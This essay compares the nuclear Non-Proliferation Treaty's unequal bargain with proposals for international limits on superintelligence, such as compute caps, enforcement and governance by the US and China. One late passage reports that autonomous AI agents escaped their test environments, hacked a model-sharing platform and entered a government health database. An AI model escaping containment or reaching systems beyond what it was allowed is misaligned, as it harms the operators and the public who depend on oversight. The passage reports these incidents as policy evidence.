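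This is a good argument against favouring Saudi Arabia, but a weaker one for letting South Korea enrich uranium. Washington could also be consistent by refusing both, and Davenport points to an active debate in South Korea about building nuclear weapons. The newspaper also wanted consistency among "trusted partners", with South Korea treated like Japan. That standard would reward good behaviour but would not help a state that Washington distrusts. The Non-Aligned Movement, by contrast, opposes extra limits on any member under full safeguards.

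### How long "temporary" can last

Article VI contains no deadline, and the treaty has been in force for 56 years. Tannenwald accepts that the end of the inequality "may be distant" but says it "cannot be nonexistent". Progress matters to her because it gives other states reason to expect that the five will eventually lose their special rights.

A distant end date with no progress counts for very little by this test. A government can promise to disarm by 2100 without changing anything it does now, so the weapons it orders today are better evidence of its plans. Britain and France, for example, signed a fifty-year pact in 2010 to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. Smaller arsenals are not enough either. The United States and Russia made deep cuts after the Cold War, but they also modernised the weapons they kept, and complaints grew. Tannenwald would look for signs that the five do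 not intend to keep nuclear weapons forever, such as ratifying the nuclear test ban, forgoing modernisation and promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

The nuclear powers prefer to tie disarmament to a condition rather than a date. They say they cannot disarm until the security situation improves and other countries stop seeking the bomb. A condition can make an exemption temporary, as when emergency powers lapse at the end of an emergency. But the five decide for themselves whether this condition has been met, and their own rivalry is a large part of the insecurity they cite. If they can prolong their exemption by staying on bad terms with one another, it is hard to call it temporary. Indonesia made a similar point for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2024, saying that disarmament "must not be conditional on the geopolitical security environment", according to a United Nations record.

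In 2026 the movement asked for benchmarks with deadlines, and for standard reports on warheads, delivery vehicles and stocks of fissile material. These would at least have let members check whether the inequality was shrinking. The conference did not come close to agreeing to them. An early draft included the principle that a permanent treaty does not imply permanent possession. That principle set no date and required no cuts, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that even it was missing from the later text. With no deadline, and with all five modernising their arsenals, the case for calling the inequality temporary is now very weak.

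Even so, few members conclude that they are free to build a bomb. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary from a British think tank, argues that when one side stalls, the treaty stays legally binding but loses political legitimacy. Tannenwald makes a similarly limited claim, that most states will see *further* non-proliferation measures as legitimate only if disarmament advances.

### Why members stay

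Tannenwald considers the objection that complaints about fairness may be "cheap talk", since the treaty has lasted for decades despite them. Perhaps members stay because they do not want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons, and would stay even if the five never disarmed. There is good evidence for this. Almost no member has left, and the Arms Control Association reports that members expressed general support for the treaty throughout the 2026 conference. Müller, who strongly criticises the five, also thinks resentment has made non-aligned states "lose sight of the common good" that the treaty provides.

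Some conservative critics go further and call the complaints a cover for states that want the bomb. India's private papers from 1968 support this in India's case, but the explanation fails in general because many of the states that complain, such as Ireland and New Zealand, are not seeking nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald replies mainly that the treaty needs more from its members than continued membership. A state can keep its own promise and still refuse stronger inspections or care little whether Iran keeps its promise. She accepts that security and economic interests explain some of this reluctance. In his essay for the Hiroshima Report (2013), Müller adds that resentment divides members when one of them breaks the rules, which is when they most need to act together.

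Continued membership also does not show that members think the treaty is fair. A worker may keep an underpaid job because unemployment would be worse. But self-interest may hold the treaty together for longer than its critics expect. About a decade ago, Müller warned in *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty in Jeopardy?* that the treaty might erode or even collapse as support declined. It has not collapsed, but it shows signs of erosion. Elbahtimy found that by the last day of the 2026 conference, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the weakened text passed.

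## The view that one ban must bind every state

Supporters of a universal ban think the NPT went wrong by making an exception for five states. If a treaty forbids the same thing to every member from the start, no member has to trust a promise that an exception will end. Three treaties take this approach. The great powers have joined the bans on biological and chemical weapons but not the ban on nuclear weapons.

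### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave members nine months to destroy their germ weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. It also requires members to destroy their stocks, while international inspectors watch. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, in both cases years after their deadlines.

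Some states have broken treaties that set equal rules for all. The Soviet Union secretly violated the biological convention, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical convention in 2013. The biological convention still has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. Arguments about fairness also continued. The Australia Group, a club of exporters, has its own controls on chemicals and biological materials, and non-aligned states complain that these hamper trade even with countries that comply with both conventions. Egypt refuses to join the chemical convention as long as Israel remains outside the NPT.

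The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was meant to ban the weapons for every state. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and a Costa Rican diplomat chaired the negotiations. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the text. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to participate, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

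The treaty prohibits members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, with no exception for states that had them before a certain date. A nuclear-armed state can join before it has disarmed, but it must take its weapons out of service at once and destroy them within ten years, a deadline that members have set and that may be extended. By late 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and 26 more states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection.

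On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said that they refused to join because the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for 70 years. In 2018 all five recognised nuclear-weapon states said that the treaty risked undermining the NPT. India's refusal is harder to reconcile with its past position, because it had rejected the NPT as unequal and had called for universal disarmament for decades. India said that the talks belonged in the Conference on Disarmament and that a ban needed proper verification. The 2017 treaty is weak on verification, much of which it leaves for later negotiation, but India could have pressed that point at the talks.

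The members have not softened their position to attract the nuclear powers. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less respectable even in countries that never join, but there is little sign of this so far. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly told the conference he expected the number to grow.

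The great powers accepted the bans on biological and chemical weapons largely because they had already decided they could do without those weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, and agreed with the Soviet Union in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Both still had nuclear arsenals to fall back on. An equal ban on superintelligence would require the leading states to stop pursuing something they might come to value as much as nuclear weapons, though no state would have to destroy an existing arsenal.

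### A draft ban on superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a full draft of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They think superintelligence built too early could kill everyone. The ban would last until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think may take decades. They cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning something in advance, since states agreed to it before armies had made much use of such weapons. The precedent is modest because the protocol covers only use and transfer, and few generals thought such lasers would decide a war.

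No member could develop superintelligence, try to develop it or let anyone in its territory do so. Since nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, the draft also limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training any model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and wait for approval.
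- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Any larger group of chips would have to be at a declared site, where inspectors would monitor its use continuously. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips. The draft would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods could let developers get around the compute limits. It encourages work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and the authority that runs the agreement could allow larger training runs for some of them.

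These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times as much compute as the upper limit allows. The ceiling in Sundeep Waslekar's "inverse NPT" is 10,000 times higher. India's own language models used about 10^23 operations by Waslekar's figures, so they would have needed approval under the draft agreement but not under his plan. A strict ban therefore restricts many others besides the leaders, even though the leaders lose the most from it.

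American and Chinese companies would have to stop training frontier models, many of their researchers would have to change fields, and each government would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the costs, although critics of such bans fear that the bans would preserve that lead. Developers could keep running the models they already had, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Even so, the burden would fall very differently from the NPT's, because most inspections would take place in the leading countries, where most of the chips are.

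### Countries that stay outside

A country could not easily refuse to join the way India refused to join the NPT. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips, including those made with a process that dates from around 2011 and is common in ordinary electronics. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three for the NPT, and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving.

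If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions" against it, whether or not it was a member. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft requires credible evidence and a proportionate response, and except in emergencies states must first try measures such as sanctions. The attacking state must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the threat as a pretext for regime change or annexation. Other members promise not to retaliate.

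Such a promise can bind only the states that make it, so a country that never joined would keep its ordinary right not to be attacked. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". But training a model is not an armed attack, and the Non-Aligned Movement has long opposed wider readings of that article.

### Who would run the ban

The same prohibitions bind every member, but members do not have equal power to apply them. The governing council would begin with only the United States and China. They would choose the head of the technical authority, and each could veto its decisions. They could admit other states to the council but would not have to.

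The United States and China would also have a direct role inside other countries. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present, and approve in writing, before anyone trained a model in the middle band. A university in São Paulo would therefore need permission from two foreign governments to train a medium-sized Portuguese model. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers abroad and work as auditors inside organisations they considered risky. The technical authority would have to pass all its information to the American and Chinese governments, and no other member would have a right to receive all of it.

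Chip-making raises a dispute like the one over uranium enrichment. Members could normally buy chips, but both council members would have to approve any sale of chip-making machines, after judging how likely the buyer was to divert the machines or leave the agreement. Countries with chip factories could keep them, subject to monitoring, while a country without one might never get permission to buy the machines, even if it was a member and had kept every rule.

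Scher and colleagues say they modelled their draft's surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it. Their draft instead requires every council member to agree, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, but most developing countries have nothing comparable and would have to rely on what those two chose to tell them.

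The draft's amendment rule is more unequal than the NPT's. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment to the NPT, but an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. Under the draft, an amendment would bind every member once the council agreed. Other members could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

A ban could have the same limits without this structure. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, which shares much of the wording, gives every member one vote in an annual conference that sets overall policy. The permanent members of the Security Council have reserved seats on the treaty's council but no veto, and a majority of the council can order an inspection. An international agency, rather than two governments, reviews training runs and keeps the details confidential unless it finds a violation. If the agency neither replies nor asks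 for more time within 30 days, the developer can go ahead. This version is much fairer, but the United States and China may be less willing to accept it, because other states could outvote them on inspections of their own data centres.

### Who gains if nobody builds it

Campaigners for a ban argue that strong states should want one for their own sake. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building a technology that could overpower any government. The argument depends on his view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. A state can control its nuclear weapons, so having them can make it safer. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, so a government would lose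 nothing worth having by giving it up.

The quarrel over haves and have-nots largely disappears only if nobody can control superintelligence, because then no state could benefit from having it. But Scher and colleagues say that a developer who managed to align a superintelligence, meaning to make it reliably pursue the intended goals, might gain unrivalled economic and military power. A government that thinks its own scientists could manage this has a reason to refuse the ban or leave it later. The drafters reply that even a ten per cent chance of human extinction is too high. That is a strong reply, but a leader who believes a rival is about to win may still take the risk.

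Most developing countries face a simpler choice because they are not racing to develop advanced AI. They would suffer fully from a catastrophe but could expect only a small part of the profits and none of the military advantage. A halt removes that danger, and they would give up less for it than the United States or China. They would still lose something, because new medicines or better crops developed with more advanced AI could eventually reach them.

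In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make a related case but don't propose a ban. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and argue that many developing countries are especially exposed to it. These countries have long competed through cheap labour. If AI can do call-centre and computer work, and later control robots in factories, companies in rich countries may bring those jobs home. The gains would go mostly to the countries that develop the models.

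The paper also warns of deadlier wars, more durable dictatorships, mass manipulation and the further weakening of local cultures. The sixth danger it lists is that developers fail to make advanced AI act on human values, which could lead to human extinction. The authors recognise that poverty and conflict already take up most of the attention of the governments concerned, but say these governments cannot leave the subject to others. The authors want everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop AI.

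This supports restraint in general more than it supports a ban on superintelligence. AI could replace call-centre workers or help a dictator long before it surpassed the best human experts at everything. A ban on superintelligence alone would prevent the last of the six dangers but do little about the others. The draft agreement's low limits would do more because they would hold back the general-purpose models that might cause such harm, but they would also restrict models that developing countries wanted to train themselves.

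### Equal rules and unequal enforcement

The main objection to a universal ban is that only strong states could enforce it, and that they would enforce it against weak ones. Kenya would have the same formal right to disable a data centre in Nevada as the United States would have to disable one in Kenya, but only the United States could do it. The precedents that Scher and colleagues give for protective actions strengthen the objection. They include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. In each case, powerful states acted against a developing country.

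The council would review every attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, and the draft does not require members to recuse themselves from reviews of their own conduct. The United States could block a finding that an American strike was unjustified. Economic pressure would also be one-sided. Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because Western countries and similar democracies control the supply chain for advanced chips, and he suggests export controls and sanctions against countries outside the ban. A government in Africa or South Asia could reasonably see that control as a reason to distrust the ban. The politicians and former officials he lists as supporters are all American, British or Canadian.

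Scher and colleagues say that their arrangement reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", because no agreement can work without the United States and China. They do not claim that it is equal. They also say that a small council can act quickly when AI changes quickly, and they leave negotiators to decide which other countries should join it. Their draft allows gentler inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and they admit that this could damage the agreement if others thought it unfair.

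Their best answer on the use of force is that a state that felt sufficiently threatened would attack with or without a treaty, so it is better to write down when an attack is acceptable and when it must end. Iran had no such rules to appeal to in 2025. But rules that permit some attacks can also make those attacks easier to launch, especially when the other members have promised not to respond.

The point about power explains why the United States and China might accept the draft, but it gives other governments no reason to think the terms are fair. Those governments would also come late to the negotiations. The drafters suggest that the two powers first build trust with each other and then lead the talks on the limits, with other countries joining along the way. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main draft of the NPT in much the same way.

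Whether the ban bound every state equally would also depend on the two powers remaining rivals. While they distrusted each other, each would have a strong reason to make sure the other kept to the limits. If they decided together that superintelligence had become safe enough to build, they could amend the agreement without anyone else's vote.

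## The view that unequal restraint is justified by safety

Defenders of unequal restraint admit that the NPT favours five states, but they argue that if thirty countries had nuclear weapons instead of nine, everyone would be in more danger, including the countries that still had none. Some people make a similar argument for letting only a few trusted developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

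In the nuclear case, Christopher Ford has defended this view in detail since at least 2009. He was the Bush administration's lead negotiator on the NPT and later an assistant secretary of state under Trump.

### Fewer nuclear powers

The argument began with Ireland, a state that has never had nuclear weapons. In 1958, a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ireland proposed a UN resolution against their spread. According to *Fighting Proliferation*, an American book, the resolution drew attention to accidental war and to "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear power's attack draws in the large ones. Because preventing such wars helps states with and without the bomb, the book treats prevention as the treaty's overriding purpose, worth having even if the safeguards discriminate.

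Simple arithmetic supports the Irish worry. Among n nuclear powers, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that could fight each other, so five states make 10 pairs, nine make 36 and thirty would make 435. Most pairs would never come close to war, like Britain and France today. But new nuclear powers usually want the bomb because of a hostile neighbour, so the added pairs would include some of the most dangerous. Each new arsenal also adds a risk of accident, theft or seizure in a coup.

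States without nuclear weapons also protect one another. Ford (2023), in *Learning from the NPT Regime's Challenges*, describes the treaty as a worldwide exchange of promises that gives each non-nuclear state confidence that its neighbours and rivals will not get nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil are each safer because of the other's promise, whatever the United States does with its own warheads. Ford concludes that nobody benefits more than the "have nots", because they have no nuclear weapons with which to deter a neighbour that cheats. This is a good answer to the view that the treaty serves only the five nuclear-weapon states, though it does not show that they have earned their extra advantage.

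Ford acknowledged limits to this argument. In the same talk he said it was easy to imagine a time when nobody could "in good conscience" preach non-proliferation to a small democracy threatened by Russia, China or North Korea. He also thought the rules work best on the countries that need them least. South Korea and Egypt seem to have stopped their undeclared nuclear work after it came to light in 2004 and 2005, while Iran and North Korea carried on. He complained that Russia and China had become lax about proliferation because it makes trouble for the United States. By his account, then, two of the five privileged states were neglecting the safety role that is supposed to justify their privilege.

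### Whether survival outweighs fairness

In *Haves and Have Nots*, a 2011 post on his own website, Ford went further and argued that fairness is the wrong standard for nuclear weapons. He gave the examples of the Byzantines, who kept the recipe for Greek fire secret, and Viking settlers in North America, who refused to trade iron swords to the local people. The people denied these weapons wanted them, but as far as Ford knew, they did not call the monopoly unfair. He thought complaints of unfairness were especially out of place with nuclear weapons because these could destroy humanity, and he considered an unfair arrangement "a perfectly good solution" if it prevents that.

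He also saw a contradiction in the critics' position. They often say that the five can safely give up their nuclear weapons because the weapons are useless, but in that case the states without them are missing nothing. If the weapons are decisive, it is no surprise that their owners want to keep them.

The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a critic can hold that a weapon benefits its owner but harms the world and should be abolished, much as a factory may profit from dumping waste in a river. Ford's main argument is better, but it only rules out making the world fairer by giving more countries the bomb, and leaves disarmament open as another way. Ford also accepted that whether anyone should have these weapons is a real moral question. If survival comes first, the existing arsenals are part of the danger too, and the United States and Russia own most of the warheads.

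The argument also assumes that an unfair arrangement can last. If resentment made other states less willing to enforce the rules, unfairness would itself become a safety problem. Ford therefore needed to show that unfairness does not weaken enforcement, and he had begun making that case two years earlier.

### The "credibility thesis"

Ford (2009), in *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the “Credibility Thesis”*, used the term “credibility thesis” for a belief he thought his colleagues had never examined. The thesis holds that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have lost credibility by not taking disarmament seriously, and that other countries have therefore been slow to act against Iran and North Korea. On this view, if the five, and above all the United States, showed that they meant to disarm, other countries would help enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

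The thesis claims an indirect effect through third countries, such as Brazil or South Africa, which vote on sanctions and decide whether to accept tougher inspections. It does not say that Iran wants a bomb because America has one, and Ford acknowledged in the 2009 paper that few people seriously argue this.

Ford first disputed that the five had done so little. In *Rebutting False Disarmament Narratives in Support of NPT Diplomacy* (Ford 2019), a speech he gave as assistant secretary of state, he said that the United States had cut its arsenal by about 88 per cent since the Cold War. He recalled a head of the UN's disarmament office telling him that the cuts earned no credit because America no longer needed the weapons. Ford found this absurd, since countries will disarm only when they feel they can do without the weapons. He is right that such cuts count as disarmament, but they are weaker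 evidence of whether a government means to give up the weapons it still thinks it needs, which is what the other members want to know.

Ford argued that disarmament had produced no cooperation. While the American and Russian arsenals shrank, three more countries openly acquired and tested nuclear weapons, and two others ran secret programmes with the help of a smuggling network. Ford granted that correlation is not causation, but he thought this record refuted the simple claim that progress on disarmament leads to progress on non-proliferation.

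The record of the 1990s was mixed. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after scrapping its bombs, Argentina and Brazil also joined, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent their inherited Soviet warheads to Russia. American disarmament may have had little to do with these decisions, since each country had its own reasons. But an assessment that counts the failures of those years against the thesis should include these cases too.

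Barack Obama provided a more direct test. In Prague in April 2009 he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, partly to win more support for the treaty. Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, looked at the results after eighteen months:

- The 2010 review conference agreed a final document, but it said nothing about the crisis over Iran.
- The Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran. Ford gave the credit to Iran itself, which had been caught building a secret enrichment plant near Qom and had rejected a fuel deal. He doubted that talk of abolition had won over Russia and China, which showed no interest in it.
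- North Korea had tested a second bomb, Saudi Arabia said it wanted to enrich uranium, and other countries were refusing to renounce enrichment as the United Arab Emirates had.

In a later piece, *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, he wrote that four years of the policy had left "shockingly little to show for it".

Eighteen months is a short time, and by Ford's own account the United States disarmed little during it. He described the cuts in Obama's new treaty with Russia as "minor or notional" and noted that American weapons remained in Europe, the Senate had not ratified the nuclear test ban, and the government had recommitted to modernising its weapons laboratories. Obama's first years are good evidence that speeches about disarmament achieve little. The deep cuts after the Cold War are a better test of disarmament itself, but their effect is hard to isolate because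 so much else changed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Ford expected the reply that America had not disarmed enough, and he called it unfalsifiable. As long as any warheads remain, someone can blame a failure on them. His complaint is fair against the extreme version of the thesis, but a more modest version can be tested, for instance by checking whether the countries that care most about disarmament vote differently on inspections after the five recognized nuclear powers make concessions.

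Some people who disagree with Ford about much else support his view of decisions to build the bomb. Russ Wellen, a blogger who favours disarmament, conceded in *A Nonproliferation and Disarmament Colloquy* (Wellen and Ford, 2010) that Ford was probably right that American disarmament has no bearing on the plans of would-be nuclear powers. In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (2021), Adam Scheinman judged the evidence linking disarmament steps to specific non-proliferation outcomes "thin". He had been Obama's special representative for non-proliferation, so he had no obvious reason to belittle Obama's policy.

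The dispute over third countries is less settled. Tannenwald argues that grievances about fairness shape how states see their interests, and a Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, also contradicts Ford's position. Ford does accept one link between disarmament and nonproliferation. In his reply to Wellen, he wrote that nobody will disarm completely while nuclear weapons are still spreading, so countries that want abolition have their own reason to enforce the treaty.

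### A few trusted builders of AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a four-part plan. It starts with national rules for the largest training runs, which at the time meant those using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An International AI Agency would check that each country's rules were good enough. A "Secure Chips Agreement", his equivalent of the NPT, would stop countries without approved rules from importing the most advanced AI chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies could carry out frontier training together at a few heavily guarded sites.

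Belfield proposes giving other countries access to chips if they accept the agency's safeguards. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes civil nuclear power. The chip agreement is fairer than the NPT in one way, because it sorts countries by conduct. A state that regulated its developers properly could qualify at any time, whereas India could never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state after missing the 1967 cut-off.

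The joint project is closer to a club. American allies would join from the start, while agreements with adversaries come last in Belfield's sequence. A country could follow every rule and still have no part in building the most capable models. The cost alone would exclude most countries. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier model might need a five-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

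Belfield also noted that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This would make the agreement easier to enforce and leave a country that was refused chips with very few other sellers. He accepted that his plan would be much less useful if better algorithms made huge amounts of compute unnecessary.

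Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different division in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The non-proliferation part of their plan targets terrorists and other "rogue actors". Governments would track advanced chips, much as they track fissile material, and prevent smuggling. Companies would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and would build in safeguards against uses such as designing a virus. The leading states could keep developing AI, while the mutual threat of sabotage would deter bids for superintelligence.

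This plan does not list permitted states, and its hierarchy would come from power alone. It would make other countries safer from terrorists armed with AI, but they would have no vote on how the leading states use their own systems.

The safety argument for a small club is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, having fewer copies, held by fewer people, reduces the risk, and a country without AI companies benefits from this as much as the United States does. A small club could also reduce the pressure to race, since its members would not have to compete to stay ahead of one another.

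The safety argument for unequal restraint is much weaker when the danger is that developers lose control of a superintelligence. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945, so limiting the number of owners has at least been compatible with survival. But a single uncontrollable superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, even if the most trusted country in the world built it. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. That may well be true, but it does not make a joint project safer than having nobody build superintelligence.

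### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two leading AI powers set out their positions on 23 September 2026, at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Two days later, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

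China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called for a global framework with broad agreement, with the UN as the main channel and more say for developing countries. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology.

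Fu's speech suited China as well as many developing countries. The "small circles" he condemned are the kind of club that could deny China advanced chips, and the new intergovernmental AI organisation he invited others to join is in Shanghai. Xinhua reported no offer to limit China's frontier models. China was asking for wider participation and open technology, and it could have both while still developing AI as fast as possible.

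That same week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States also set up a regular bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it the "AI Dialogue".

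The American name for the dialogue is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The two governments therefore did not agree to discuss superintelligence proper, let alone ban it. It was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

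On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether the November exchange has taken place.

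The dialogue gives neither country a right that others lack and forbids nothing to anyone, so it is much less than a club of permitted developers. Its closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which made everyone a little safer without requiring other countries to give anything up. But the same two governments later wrote most of the NPT together, so other governments have reason to watch what the dialogue leads to.

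### Whether to trust a safety argument from those who gain

People who benefit from a rule can be right about its merits. Ford's claim that Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb would be just as true if a Brazilian made it. A safety argument is easier to believe when people the rule disadvantages also accept it, and Ireland, which gained no privilege from the treaty and still criticises the five nuclear-weapon states, was making a version of this one in 1958.

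Self-interest matters more when the argument depends on judgement. Someone has to decide how many countries can safely have the technology, which ones can be trusted with it, and when the world is safe enough for their privilege to end. Evidence rarely settles these questions, and under the NPT the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have decided the last one themselves.

Critics also suspect that the privileged states use promises of disarmament to get other states to comply with non-proliferation. Anne Harrington, in *The Strategy of Non-proliferation*, compares the pledge to disarm with America's Cold War threat to fight a nuclear war for its allies. Both were hard to believe, and Washington had to work to make them credible. She argues that its disarmament policy would revive the non-proliferation regime but would not produce a world without nuclear weapons. Ford could reply that he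 never asked anyone to rely on such a pledge, since he thinks non-proliferation is justified even if disarmament never comes. His position is more honest than an insincere promise, but it offers the other members less than many of them thought they had been promised.

Recent AI incidents give a further reason to doubt this view. Shortly before the Security Council met, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. OpenAI is an American company that almost any club of trusted builders would include. Its mistakes make it hard to argue that the present leaders can be left to look after everyone's safety, although this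 does not show that a newcomer would be more careful.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs that panel, told the Council that frontier AI poses three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he called for international agreements on making AI safe by design. A small club might reduce the risk of misuse, but its design would concentrate power, another of the threats Bengio named.

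The American government does not rely mainly on safety. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Ford argues that other countries should accept inequality because it keeps them alive, but America's wish to stay ahead does not give them that reason.

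## What Article VI requires and whether the five nuclear states have met it

Critics accuse the five nuclear-weapon states of breaking a promise to disarm under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ford replies that in Article VI, a single sentence of 48 words that diplomats settled in March 1968, these states promised only to negotiate.

### The wording

Every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures towards:

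- an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date"
- nuclear disarmament, with no date
- a treaty on "general and complete disarmament" under international control, also with no date

General and complete disarmament would require countries to give up nearly all their armed forces as well as their nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed plans for it in 1962, and hardly anyone has negotiated seriously about it since.

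"Good faith" requires more than attending talks. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, said in a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed that states with a duty to negotiate must make the talks meaningful. A state fails to do so if it insists on its own position and will not consider any change. A nuclear power that attended talks only to refuse everything would therefore breach Article VI. But the clause does not name any specific measure that a government must accept.

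### A duty to negotiate or a duty to disarm

Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that members must try to negotiate but need not succeed. Articles I and II of the treaty are flat prohibitions, so the drafters knew how to write a firm obligation. They could have required members to conclude disarmament agreements, but they wrote "pursue". A government can honestly pursue an agreement and fail because others refuse.

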